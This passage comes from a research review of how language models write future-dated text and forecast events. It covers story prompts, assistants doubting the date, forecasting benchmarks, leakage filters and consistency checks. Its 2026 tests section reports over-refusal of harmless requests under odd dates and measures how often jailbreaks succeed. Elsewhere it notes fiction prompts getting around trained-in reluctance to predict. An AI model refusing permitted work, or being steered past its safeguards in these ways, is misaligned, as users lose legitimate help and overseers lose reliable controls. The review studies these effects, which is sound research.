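The figures changed when the speaker changed, even though official statistics don't depend on who reads them out. The model was probably writing what each character might say, rather than reporting a single expectation about 2022.

A third story prompt added that Russia had invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and that the US and Europe were leading an embargo on Russian oil and gas. GPT-3.5's median inflation figure jumped in March, so it may have inferred a consequence of the new premise. But with this information, GPT-4's figures were generally lower and less accurate, even though an energy embargo should push prices up.

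### The speech as an extrapolation

Powell's speech is set 13 months after the end of the training data, so the first two tests of a coherent extrapolation can be applied to it. The first is whether the text keeps to its date. The prompt sets the speech in October 2022 and specifies which months Powell should look back on, so a speech that recites all the figures passes easily.

The second test is whether the world changes plausibly with distance in time. GPT-3.5's median inflation figure stayed close to the actual rate until November 2021, then drifted down to about 3.75% by May 2022. This is plausible because many economists in September 2021 expected inflation to fade. The speech therefore passes, but it reads like a 2021 forecast written in the past tense. GPT-4's answers are less convincing, because they were spread about as widely for October 2021, one month after the cutoff, as for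 August 2022, eleven months after it. The spread should have been wider for August 2022, which was harder to predict.

Developers can also ask for this kind of writing directly. *Time-R1* (2025) prompts a model for three news headlines and abstracts that might appear on a given future date, and tells it to write from the perspective of that date instead of predicting from the present. This should help with the first test. *Time-R1* also tells the model to reason from current trends and avoid extreme scenarios, which may work against the second test for distant dates, because a faithful account of 2050 would probably include some things that look extreme today.

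### Why the stories did better

Pham and Cunningham argue that story prompts draw out a predictive ability that direct questions don't. The simplest alternative explanation is that the models often declined to answer the direct questions. When asked directly about Best Actor, GPT-3.5 named several nominees in 55 trials, gave no pick in 28, and chose Will Smith, the correct answer, in the other 17. Since every single-name pick was already correct, the increase from 17% to 80% with story prompts came from the model choosing one name more often.

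When asked directly about Best Actor, GPT-4 named a single person in 26 trials, and 19 of these answers (73%) were Smith. In the stories, it named a single person in 97 trials, all correctly. For Best Actress, about 22% of its direct picks were right, compared with 42% of all its stories. GPT-4 was therefore still more accurate in the stories, but by much less than the difference in the table.

A direct question ending with "answer with one name" might have removed the rest. The study didn't include such a question, so it can't separate the effect of a future setting from the effect of forcing a choice. Pham and Cunningham suspect that OpenAI had trained its models to avoid predictions, and that fiction gets around this training.

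The stories also made wrong answers more consistent. GPT-3.5 named J. K. Simmons as Best Supporting Actor in 83% of stories, up from 21% of direct answers. For Best Actress, its most common answer changed from one wrong name, Kristen Stewart, to another, Olivia Colman.

Another explanation is that the winners were easy to predict. Pham and Cunningham chose the Oscars partly because they expected success, and they note that people saw Smith as a strong contender throughout 2021. Both kinds of prompt also gave the models the list of nominees, which is information from 2022. There were only five awards, and 100 trials on the same award are repeated samples of one forecast. In the stories, GPT-4's most frequent choice was right for all four acting awards. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since random guessing would get all four right only once in 625 attempts. But the study doesn't compare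 GPT-4 with a film critic who had read the press up to September 2021 and then saw the nominees, which would be a better baseline than chance.

The hardest explanation to rule out is that GPT-4 had seen text from 2022. Pham and Cunningham tested this by asking both models for winning lottery numbers, the champion and last four teams in a college basketball tournament, and the highest-grossing films of early 2022. Both models failed all of these questions under both kinds of prompt. The lottery question is a poor check, because a model probably wouldn't memorize the numbers even if they were in its training data. The basketball and film questions are better evidence that the models lacked broad knowledge of 2022.

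Web access is also unlikely, since the research assistants finished the Oscar trials on 4 May 2023, about a week before OpenAI offered subscribers web browsing through Bing. GPT-3.5's failures are further evidence against web access. But we can infer little from them about GPT-4's parameters, because two models with the same stated cutoff can have different training data. Stated cutoffs can also be ambiguous. *LLMLagBench* lists an AI21 model for which the developer's own documents give both March and August 2024 as the cutoff.

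A small amount of later text would matter most for heavily covered events, and the 2022 Oscars were heavily covered because Will Smith slapped the presenter Chris Rock on stage shortly before winning. DeBose's 99% also looks suspicious, because *West Side Story* opened in December 2021 and the training data should have contained no reviews of her performance. The model could still have guessed that she would win, because Rita Moreno had won the same award for the same role in the 1961 film.

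The Best Picture results are evidence against leakage, since a model trained on text about the ceremony should have named *CODA* more often than 18% of the time. So are the inflation predictions, which missed the biggest economic news of the year. Leakage remains possible for the acting awards, but it doesn't explain the results as a whole. Searching the stories for details nobody could have guessed, such as the slap, would have been a further check.

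### Assistants that doubt today's date

Real dates after an assistant's training cutoff come up regularly in everyday use. In April 2025, a user started the thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* on Google's developer forum. While the user was debugging a script, the model's reasoning described a 2025 timestamp in the output as far in the future and probably caused by a faulty clock. When the user wrote that the day was 3 April 2025, the reasoning listed a typing error as the most likely explanation, and the answer gave the date as 3 April 2024.

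This reply fails the first test of a coherent extrapolation because it doesn't keep to the date in its context. Others in the thread reported similar problems. One person wasted time looking for a wrong date in a computer system because the model kept attributing a fault to one.

Several replies pointed out that a language model has no clock, and that the developer version of Gemini has no search or date tool by default. Guessing 2024 is an understandable mistake when the model hasn't been given the date, but repeating it after the user has supplied the date is harder to excuse, since people always use a model some time after its training data ends.

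Andrej Karpathy talked with Gemini 3 on 17 November 2025, the day before the model's release. Its pretraining data went only through 2024, according to Digital Watch. While the model was offline, it rejected Karpathy's repeated attempts to prove that it was 2025. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* reports that once the model could search the web, it accepted the date, apologised and wrote that it was suffering from "temporal shock". Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that other people responded with similar stories about language models. All these news reports are based on Karpathy's one post, so they count as a single observation.

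Search results do not always remove this doubt. In the Gemini 3 reasoning from February 2026 that a user posted online, news about newer language models was treated as speculation, even though the model had the date and search results. When the user asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, the reasoning included the possibilities that the system clock was wrong, that the user wanted predictions, or that the setting was fictional. These resemble two of the three readings of a future-dated text, that it is mislabelled or that it was invented in the present.

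That resemblance suggests that an assistant may have learned in pretraining to treat any date after its cutoff as an error or an invention, and may still do so even though people always use it after its cutoff. But nobody has tested this explanation on Gemini, and post-training could have caused the doubt in other ways, for example by including many artificial scenarios.

Such anecdotes show that a current assistant can reject a true date even when someone insists on it. They can't show how often this happens, because people share the funny cases and not the ones where the model accepts the date. The anecdotes also leave out much of the setup, such as the system prompt.

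### Systematic tests in 2026

The most systematic evidence on implausible dates concerns refusals. Zahran and colleagues gave six models 100 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and varied the date in the system prompt. Ordinary dates from 2024 to 2026 did not significantly change any model's refusal rate, but some dates outside that period did. Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate rose from 6% to between 18% and 22%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 9% to between 24% and 31%, under dates that included 1941, 1963 and two in the far future. Mistral-24B's rose from 12% to 24% under some dates.

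They also collected 786 jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers) that had worked on Llama-3.2-3B. Between 68% and 85% still worked at eight random dates from 2024 to 2026, compared with 52% to 58% at four random dates outside those years.

Implausible dates can make some models more cautious about both harmless and harmful requests, so a user who sets a prompt in 2300 may get more refusals. Those refusals don't establish that the model disbelieves the future setting, because past dates had the same effect and a model can refuse a request without questioning its date.

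*Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) studies what models do with search results about recent changes. It uses 225 facts whose values changed after 16 February 2026, the latest stated cutoff of any model in the study. For 223 of these facts, every model received the same ten search results. Without searching, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna correctly answered 24 of 103 open questions, so a model can infer or guess some of the changes.

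A model that gives the old value when the new one is in its search results might be treating the new one as fictional, as Gemini did in its reasoning. It might also never have opened the page, so the study counts the searches in which a model opened no pages. To test for disbelief alone, researchers could show models real recent news alongside invented news with the same dates, and count how often the answers and the reasoning treat each as real.

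### Base models

All the models in these tests and anecdotes had gone through post-training, which affects when a model refuses, hedges or suspects a test. There is very little evidence on how a base model continues a future-dated document. Hubinger and colleagues tried some of their alignment prompts on the base version of davinci, an older OpenAI model. When the most probable token was chosen at every step, the model mostly repeated itself or reproduced memorized text. Its continuations still suggested that a document titled "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" would not contain a full solution. However, that prompt had no future date.

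The best measurements come from the verb tense test, in which a base model usually continues "In 2040 there" with "will". This is the correct tense, because nothing in the prompt suggests that the writer lives after 2040. The test therefore shows how a base model writes about the future, but it doesn't measure whether the model can write as if 2040 had already passed.

In a footnote, van Adrichem and colleagues point out that a sentence beginning "In 2030, they said that in 2027 there" should continue with "were", because the speakers are looking back. They mention this only to mark the limits of their own prompts, but it suggests a better test. Researchers could give base models many such openings, with both years after the cutoff and their order sometimes reversed, and check whether the tense fits the speaker's date. They could then replace "In 2030, they said that" with a newspaper heading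 dated 2058. If the tense fit the speaker's date but not the heading's, the model would be able to reason from a future standpoint without treating the document's date as the present.

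## How well models forecast events after their cutoff

Researchers can also ask a model how likely an event is, without using future-dated documents, and check the answer once the outcome is known. The best systems now do about as well as very good human forecasters on questions that resolve within months, largely because they read recent news. A system that forecasts well this way won't necessarily be good at writing documents dated in the future.

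### How a forecasting test works

Each question in a forecasting test has a forecast date d, a later resolution date r, and a rule for deciding the answer. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, writes the task as estimating

P(Y(r) = 1 | data up to d)

where Y(r) is 1 if the event has happened and 0 if it has not. After the resolution date, researchers calculate the Brier score.

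Forecasting scores depend heavily on question difficulty, which accounted for 62% of the variance in performance in Murphy's experiments, so forecasters should be compared on the same questions. Researchers also need a baseline, such as prediction market prices or the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents implies a probability of about 70%.

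In a live test, models answer before anyone knows the outcome. Metaculus (2026) runs one such benchmark, FutureEval, which gives major models a standard prompt and also includes tournaments for bots that developers build. Between January and April 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 scored questions, and Metaculus compared bots with professional forecasters. Outcomes can't leak in a live test, but researchers have to wait for them and can't repeat the test under the same conditions for a model released later.

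Researchers can also test forecasting on questions that have already resolved, giving the model only information from before the forecast date. Telling a model to ignore outcomes it already knows doesn't work reliably, so its training data must also end before that date.

### How search results reveal outcomes

Forecasting systems usually search for news, and a search today for last month's election will return the result. *WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that had already resolved. The models answered 68.8% correctly with a search tool that hid everything from the forecast date onwards, and 88.8% with the live web.

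A search engine's date filter only partly keeps later information out of a forecasting test. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* that publishers update articles after the publication date, and that search rankings can leak information too. For example, a search engine might rank a then-obscure politician's profile higher because she has since become prime minister.

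Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *OracleProto*, keep the live web but add a second filter. They accept a question for a model only if

κ ≤ χ < τ

where κ is the model's training cutoff, χ is the last date from which it may see information, and τ is the resolution date. The test program, which the model can't change, applies the date limit to every search. Another language model then checks the results for later information. It sees each result's title, address, date and text snippet, but never the question or the answer, so its choices can't hint at the outcome.

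Ma and colleagues ran 27 model configurations on 300 questions and found that 1.37% of search results still leaked later information. Murphy found 1.5% with similar filters. The share of forecasts affected could be higher. *OracleProto* lets a model make four searches with five results each. If leaks were spread randomly, a forecast that used all 20 results would have about a 24% chance of including at least one. The real effect is probably smaller, because leaks tend to cluster and many don't reveal the outcome. The searches extend to the day before resolution, so these are very short-range forecasts.

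*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the web with a fixed archive of 18.8 million news articles. At each forecast date, the model can search only the articles dated up to that day. Any later model can take the same test, although the archive lacks much of what a human forecaster could find. The archive could still contain later news under an earlier date if a newspaper updated an article without changing the date in its metadata.

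### Reaching the level of superforecasters

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi et al., 2024) describes an early system that searched for information, generated forecasts and combined them. According to Ma and colleagues, the system came close to the combined forecast of competitive human forecasters on its test questions.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares models with superforecasters. It takes market questions from forecasting platforms and generates dataset questions from time series, such as whether a share price will be higher in 30 days. In the early results, superforecasters ranked first, the public's median forecast second, and every language model lower. A year later, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the public had fallen to 22nd. The best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier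 score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* later put the gap at 0.017.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to produce the final probability. It was the first system to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions.

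A test of whether Cassi's accuracy differs from that of superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data are compatible with equal skill or a modest difference in either direction. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and the newest models have answered none of the same questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time and plans a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes the same objection more forcefully. The objection is sound, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer.

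Another weakness of the market questions is that the systems can see the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that, among ForecastBench forecasters with enough resolved market questions, 442 had done worse than the price and none had beaten it after a correction for the number of forecasters tested. A system can therefore score well on these questions by mostly copying the price.

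Murphy's results support the same conclusion. He used the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), which is 50 for someone who always answers 50% and 100 for a perfect forecaster. A baseline with no language model, which used only market prices and historical frequencies, scored 81.5 on market questions and 58.3 on dataset questions. Murphy's system beat this baseline by 2.3 points on market questions, which could be chance, and by a statistically significant 4.5 points on dataset questions. The questions date from late 2025, so the results don't cover the systems of summer 2026.

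On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The bot was also leading a separate competition for AI systems, so its win is less likely to have been luck.

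The Cup is still weak evidence that AI systems have better judgment than the best people. It isn't restricted to elite forecasters, and its scoring rewards being closest to the truth for longest, which favours a program that can check the news constantly. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. He thinks AI systems' main advantage is how much research they can do. Preseen's system, for instance, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another.

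### The model's own knowledge and fresh news

Results without search are more relevant to future-conditioning than results with search, because a prompt that contains only a future date gives the model no news. Ye and colleagues tested 12 models with and without search on 230 Polymarket events from March to June 2026. This period came after each model's stated cutoff, or after its release date if the cutoff was unknown.

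Most events had more than two possible outcomes. The score adds the squared errors across all of an event's outcomes, so the numbers are higher than ordinary Brier scores. The table shows six of the models and a baseline that gives every outcome the same probability.

| Forecaster | Brier, no search | Brier, with search | Accuracy, no search | Accuracy, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.650 | 0.554 | 47.0% | 56.4% |
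| GPT-5.5 | 0.698 | 0.564 | 43.9% | 57.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.725 | 0.589 | 40.3% | 52.6% |
| GLM-5 | 0.731 | 0.625 | 38.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.805 | 0.655 | 34.3% | 47.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.896 | 0.699 | 32.4% | 42.0% |
| Equal probabilities | 0.771 | 0.771 | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| Market price | 0.498 | 0.498 | 64.5% | 64.5% |

Without search, four of the 12 models scored worse than a forecast that gives every outcome equal probability, even though all of them picked the right outcome more often than chance. This suggests overconfidence. GPT-5.6 Sol clearly beat the equal-probability forecast, so some models can forecast a few months ahead from their own knowledge. Search helped every model, but none matched the market, which may have reflected information outside the archive.

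Chi and colleagues found a similar benefit from news. On questions that opened after each model's cutoff, the models answered 58.7% correctly from their own knowledge, ten points less than with date-limited search. GPT-5.4 scored 52.7% on these questions from its own knowledge, compared with 69.2% when earlier questions were included. Memory probably explains some of the difference, but only 55 questions opened after GPT-5.4's cutoff, and they may have been harder.

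A model that forecasts poorly on its own can still improve a better forecast. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, tested four models from the gpt-oss and Llama families on 4,974 yes-or-no questions, without giving them search or any outside forecasts. The best model's Brier score was 24.94% higher (worse) than that of the outside forecasts, which came from markets, crowds and statistical models. But combining the models' answers with the outside forecasts improved on those forecasts by 3.35% (95% interval 1.80% to 4.90%).

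To see why, let g be the outside probability, f the model's probability and y the outcome. The combined forecast is

h = g + λ(f − g)

where λ is the weight on the model. The best weight and the resulting reduction in the Brier score are

λ* = −E[(f − g)(g − y)] / E[(f − g)²]

gain = (E[(f − g)(g − y)])² / E[(f − g)²]

The gain therefore depends on whether the model's disagreements tend to correct the outside forecaster's errors. Suppose a market gives 60% to an event that happens and 20% to one that doesn't, for a Brier score of 0.10. A model gives 90% and 50%, for a worse score of 0.13. The formula puts a weight of one third on the model, so the combined forecasts are 70% and 30%, for a score of 0.09.

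In the experiment, the models changed the combined forecast most where few people had traded or made predictions. Showing them the outside probability first cut the measured value of combining the forecasts by about half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072. The models' own knowledge therefore contains some useful information about later events, but the improvement is small. Tiwari and colleagues left at least 31 days between each model's stated cutoff and the forecast date, but acknowledge that this can't rule out leakage.

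### Training models to forecast

In reinforcement learning, a model generates several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B this way. They had a language model turn about 248,000 news articles published between June 2023 and April 2025 into questions with short answers, such as who would become a country's next prime minister. Another model discarded unsuitable questions and removed hints about the answers, leaving 52,183 questions. When the hints were not removed, training made the model worse at forecasting.

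The model had to give an answer and a probability q that the answer was right. One part of its reward was for accuracy. The other was a version of the Brier score:

reward = 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right, and −q² if it is wrong

The reward formula gives an answer with 70% confidence 0.91 if it is right and −0.49 if it is wrong. Rewarding accuracy alone made the probabilities less reliable, but using only this formula discouraged exploration on hard questions. This may be because the formula gives little reward for improving a guess that is unlikely to be right. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports p, the expected reward is p². Improving the best guess from 2% to 5% therefore adds only 0.0021, while going from 50% to 53% adds about 0.031. A reward for accuracy adds 0.03 in both cases.

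Chandak and colleagues report that on questions from May to August 2025, the trained 8B model matched much larger proprietary models in accuracy and calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, events it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Retrieval also improved the forecasts substantially, even though it excluded articles from the month before each resolution date.

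Outcomes are a noisy training signal, because a good forecast can turn out wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) studied this with arithmetic problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. He treated each answer as a probability, so that 60 meant a 60% chance of "yes", and trained a small model on yes-or-no outcomes drawn at random with those probabilities. In one run the model learned almost as well as one trained on the exact answers, but in another it learned little more than the answer format.

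For real events, Levy used market prices as the target. After training on the 512 Polymarket questions with the most trading, Qwen2.5 1.5B came closer to market prices than the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This shows that the small model learned to predict the price, but not that it predicted events better. Another model had summarised web information for each question, so some summaries may have quoted the odds.

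Ye and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with supervised fine-tuning on forecasts by a larger Qwen3 model, including its searches. On later events, the smaller model's Brier score fell from 0.924 to 0.749, and its accuracy rose from 34.8% to 42.8%. Equal probabilities would have scored 0.771, so this large improvement took the model from far worse than that to slightly better. Part of the gain may come from doing more research, since the trained model used its tools 3.7 times per forecast instead of 1.4.

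### Accuracy by distance from the event

Forecasts usually improve as the event approaches. Chi and colleagues tested three models at different points between a question's opening and its resolution. Accuracy rose from about 62–65% in the first third of that period to 77–80% on the day before resolution.

Ye and colleagues' results suggest that the improvement comes from news rather than from the later date. The table gives average Brier scores in the first and last thirds of an event.

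| Forecaster | First third | Last third |
|---|---|---|
| Models without search | about 0.769 | about 0.769 |
| Models with search | 0.670 | 0.606 |
| Market price | 0.597 | 0.438 |

With search, the score improved by 0.071 between forecast dates separated by the most new evidence, but by only 0.007 between those separated by the least. This is discouraging for future-conditioning with a date alone, since moving the date forward gives the model no new evidence.

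The effect of distance from the training cutoff is harder to measure. In Chi and colleagues' study, accuracy without search declined for questions that opened after the cutoff, but scores on the earlier questions may partly reflect memorized outcomes. To isolate forecasting skill, researchers would have to compare events at different distances past the cutoff and show that the questions were equally hard.

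There is almost no evidence on how well models forecast more than a year or two ahead. The Metaculus Cup covers only about four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told Hindustan Times that human judgment still has an edge over periods of years, though good AI forecasters are too new for a rigorous test. The same article cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. Skill can therefore extend the useful range of a forecast, but we can't infer from a model's results over four months how well it would describe 2050.

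### Whether correct forecasts have good reasons

A model can reach the right answer through memory, luck or a bad argument. To examine this, Chi and colleagues had language models reconstruct, after each question resolved, which events had led to the outcome. They then used two measures:

source precision = share of the model's cited sources that also appear in the reconstruction

key-event recall = share of the five most important events in the reconstruction that the model identified

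An event counted as a match only if it had similar wording and a date within seven days. The table compares correct and incorrect forecasts. In the conditions marked "causal graph", models also had to list events and the causal links between them.

| Condition | Source precision: correct | Source precision: incorrect | Key-event recall: correct | Key-event recall: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
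| Causal graph, no search | – | – | 5.1% | 4.7% |
| Search only | 63.7% | 61.5% | – | – |
| Search and causal graph | 62.6% | 48.0% | 10.8% | 8.0% |

Correct forecasts had much better sources than incorrect ones only when the model both searched and built a graph. But the graph didn't make forecasts more accurate. With both, models answered 64.4% of questions correctly, compared with 68.8% with search alone. Chi and colleagues conclude that models often find relevant evidence but fail to turn it into a good probability.

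The low recall is weaker evidence of bad reasoning than it appears, because the reconstruction includes events from after the forecast date. A good forecaster may correctly expect a bill to pass without predicting the week of the decisive committee vote. Human reviewers also accepted only 68.3% of a sample of 492 reconstructed events and rejected 23.0% for factual errors, including wrong dates and sources that didn't support the event. The study therefore shows that correct forecasts often omit relevant evidence, but it doesn't establish how many had valid reasons.

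### A probability and a document

In all these tests, the model gives an answer or a probability from the standpoint of the forecast date. Future-conditioning samples from p(text | date t), and the two can disagree. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 30% chance of winning next spring's election. If the documents it generates reflected the same expectation, she would win in about 30 of 100 newspaper reports dated the morning after the vote. Ordinary training doesn't enforce this agreement. The model might treat the report as a story by a present-day writer, who may prefer an upset. Pham and Cunningham's story prompts, for example, produced very different answers from direct questions about the same awards.

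Training models to forecast doesn't solve the problem either. Chandak and colleagues reward a model for the answer and probability it states, not for how it continues a newspaper page. This training might still change what the model writes in a future-dated document, but researchers would have to measure that separately.

Even a model that perfectly predicted future newspapers would not give probabilities directly, because newspapers write more about events that happen than about events that don't. A bank failure with a 2% chance could dominate the news if it occurred, so the share of generated articles about it would depend on both its probability and how much coverage it would get. To compare generated documents with the model's stated probabilities, researchers need documents that must report the outcome either way, such as tables of election results. They could sample many tables, compare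 how often each candidate wins with the probabilities the model states when asked, and score both after the election.

Questions that assume a condition, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash, are closer to future-conditioning. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations with experts at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that models did significantly worse on such questions about a year before the article. The experts also said that a model told to pretend it agrees with people who expect very fast AI progress gives higher estimates on every question about AI, without really working out the implications. This is a second-hand account without figures, but if a future date has a similar effect, a page dated 2035 could describe every technology as more advanced without the changes fitting together.

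## Whether a model's forecasts agree with one another

Scoring forecasts one at a time is a poor test of whether they are consistent, because the Brier score compares each probability only with its own outcome. Suppose a model gives an event a 70% chance and, when asked separately, a 40% chance of not happening. Changing these to 65% and 35%, which sum to 100%, would improve the average Brier score by only 0.0025, whether or not the event happens. A model can therefore score well on individual questions even if its forecasts contradict one another.

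### What consistency requires

Any set of probabilities that describes one picture of the future has to obey a few rules:

P(A) + P(not A) = 1

P(A and B) = P(A) · P(B | A)

P(A by 2030) ≤ P(A by 2035)

The last rule holds because anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2035. A further rule applies when someone asks a model to assume a condition:

P(A) = P(A | B) · P(B) + P(A | not B) · P(not B)

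A model's forecasts contradict one another if it gives a recession a 30% chance overall, but a 50% chance if there is a new pandemic and a 40% chance if there isn't, because the overall probability has to lie between the two conditional ones.

### Betting against the forecasts

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that probabilities are consistent exactly when nobody can bet against them and be certain of a profit. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures inconsistency by the size of the profit a bettor could guarantee against a model's forecasts.

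In an invented example, a model gives a 40% chance that a person will walk on Mars by 2030 and a 30% chance by 2035. If these were prices, a bettor could sell the 2030 contract for 40 cents, buy the 2035 contract for 30 cents and keep at least 10 cents whatever happens. She could repeat this forever at fixed prices, so the measure assumes a market where each trade moves the price. A bettor who moves a price from q to p earns ln(p/q) if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) if it doesn't, and either amount can be negative. The inconsistency score is the largest profit she can guarantee, which she gets here by moving both prices to about 34.8%.

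| First walk on Mars | Profit on "by 2030" | Profit on "by 2035" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | −0.138 | 0.149 | 0.011 |
| 2031 to 2035 | 0.083 | 0.149 | 0.232 |
| Later or never | 0.083 | −0.072 | 0.011 |

The score is therefore 0.011. Paleka and colleagues count any score of 0.01 or more as a violation. A model would score about 0.01 if it gave an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance.

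A second measure compares a model with an imaginary forecaster that simulates the world 400 times and reports how often each event occurs. This forecaster's answers would be slightly inconsistent by chance, and the measure shows how far the model's inconsistency exceeds that amount.

### Results by check and by model

Paleka and colleagues took 242 questions from forecasting platforms and generated others from news articles. GPT-4o combined them into sets. For example, it took one question about a US law on artificial intelligence and another about a Canadian policy, and wrote a third about whether both would happen. The researchers used other prompts to discard pairs with no sensible connection and sets with faulty logic. They then gave each question to a model separately and compared the answers.

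They tested eight models from 2024 on ten checks. The table shows how often three of the models failed six of the checks, and how strongly the violations on each check correlated with the Brier score across forecasters. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Check | o1-mini, news questions | GPT-4o-mini, news questions | GPT-4o, questions for 2028 | Correlation, platform questions | Correlation, news questions |
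|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event and its opposite | 52% | 43% | 49% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Same question reworded | 53% | 27% | 37% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| One event implies another | 18% | 10% | 7% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Limits on "A and B" | 23% | 20% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A) · P(B given A) | 66% | 88% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Average over a condition | 45% | 27% | 35% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

Models did best when one event implied another, as when something happening by an earlier date implies that it happens by a later one. But this rule only requires two probabilities to be in the right order, and random answers would satisfy it half the time. The rule for an event and its opposite requires the probabilities to add up to exactly 1, which random answers would almost never do. The low violation rates for implications are therefore weak evidence that models handle them better.

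The correlations are also less impressive than they look, because there were at most 15 forecasters, counting versions with and without step-by-step reasoning, and better models tend to do better at everything. With all ten checks combined, the profit measure had a correlation with the Brier score of 0.62 on platform questions and 0.49 on news questions. The error rate on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. The measure based on simulated worlds had clearly stronger correlations, at 0.85 and 0.66. On the profit measure, the two checks that multiply conditional probabilities predicted accuracy best on both sets of questions. One is in the table. The other, which extends the same rule to three events, had correlations of 0.78 and 0.75.

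Newer models still contradict themselves, though to very different degrees. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) gave 15 recent models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked for the probabilities of 14 events, such as an unusually large fall the next day. A program then found the combination of bets against the 14 answers that guaranteed the largest profit, which ranged from 0.2% of the amount staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 20% for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed far less in accuracy, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216.

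GPT-OSS-120B gave identical answers 95% of the time when asked again, so its inconsistency was mostly not random. Irrelevant remarks, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", made the inconsistency worse. It almost disappeared when all 14 events were in one prompt. This may explain why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found most models highly consistent. It compared the possible outcomes of a single event, and a model probably gives those probabilities together.

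### Whether enforcing consistency improves accuracy

Paleka and colleagues tried correcting GPT-4o-mini's forecasts with a program that also asked the opposite of each question and moved the two answers to the prices a bettor would choose. Applying this correction four times reduced violations of the rule that the two probabilities must sum to 100% from 43% to 9%. But violations of the limits on the probability of "A and B" rose from 20% to 65%, and the Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201. Using the rule about averaging over a condition worked better, improving the Brier score to 0.173 and reducing average inconsistency over the ten checks. But they found no reliable gain in accuracy across the methods they tried.

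Training for accuracy can also make forecasts more consistent. After Chandak and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model on news outcomes, the profit measure of inconsistency fell by 15% on the questions Paleka and colleagues wrote about events up to 2028. The model improved most at keeping the probability of "A and B" within the limits set by the probabilities of A and B, but it got worse at giving an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 100%.

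In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) aimed to improve accuracy and consistency together. They started with forecasts from GPT-5.1, which could search for news published before each question. For every question, another model wrote related ones: the opposite, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain in which each event implies the next. GPT-5.1 answered each question separately and gave its reasons.

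The original answers were far from consistent. The sum of the probabilities for an event and its opposite differed from 100% by about 22 percentage points (root mean square), and the sum for a full set of alternatives differed by about 47.

The researchers then trained a smaller Qwen model to read all the answers and reasons in a group and produce new probabilities. The training loss combined the Brier score with penalties for inconsistency and for moving far from the original forecasts. On 1,587 ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026, the model reduced the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138. The table compares this method with variations and simpler alternatives, showing the change from the original forecasts for each.

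| Method | Brier score | Violations of sums | Violations of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Trained without the inconsistency penalty | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Without GPT-5.1's reasons | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest consistent probabilities | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
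| GPT-5.1 told to make its answers consistent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The accuracy gain seems to come mainly from training a second model on outcomes and letting it read several sets of arguments, not from consistency. Removing the reasons made a statistically significant difference to the Brier score, but removing the inconsistency penalty, or even the related questions, did not.

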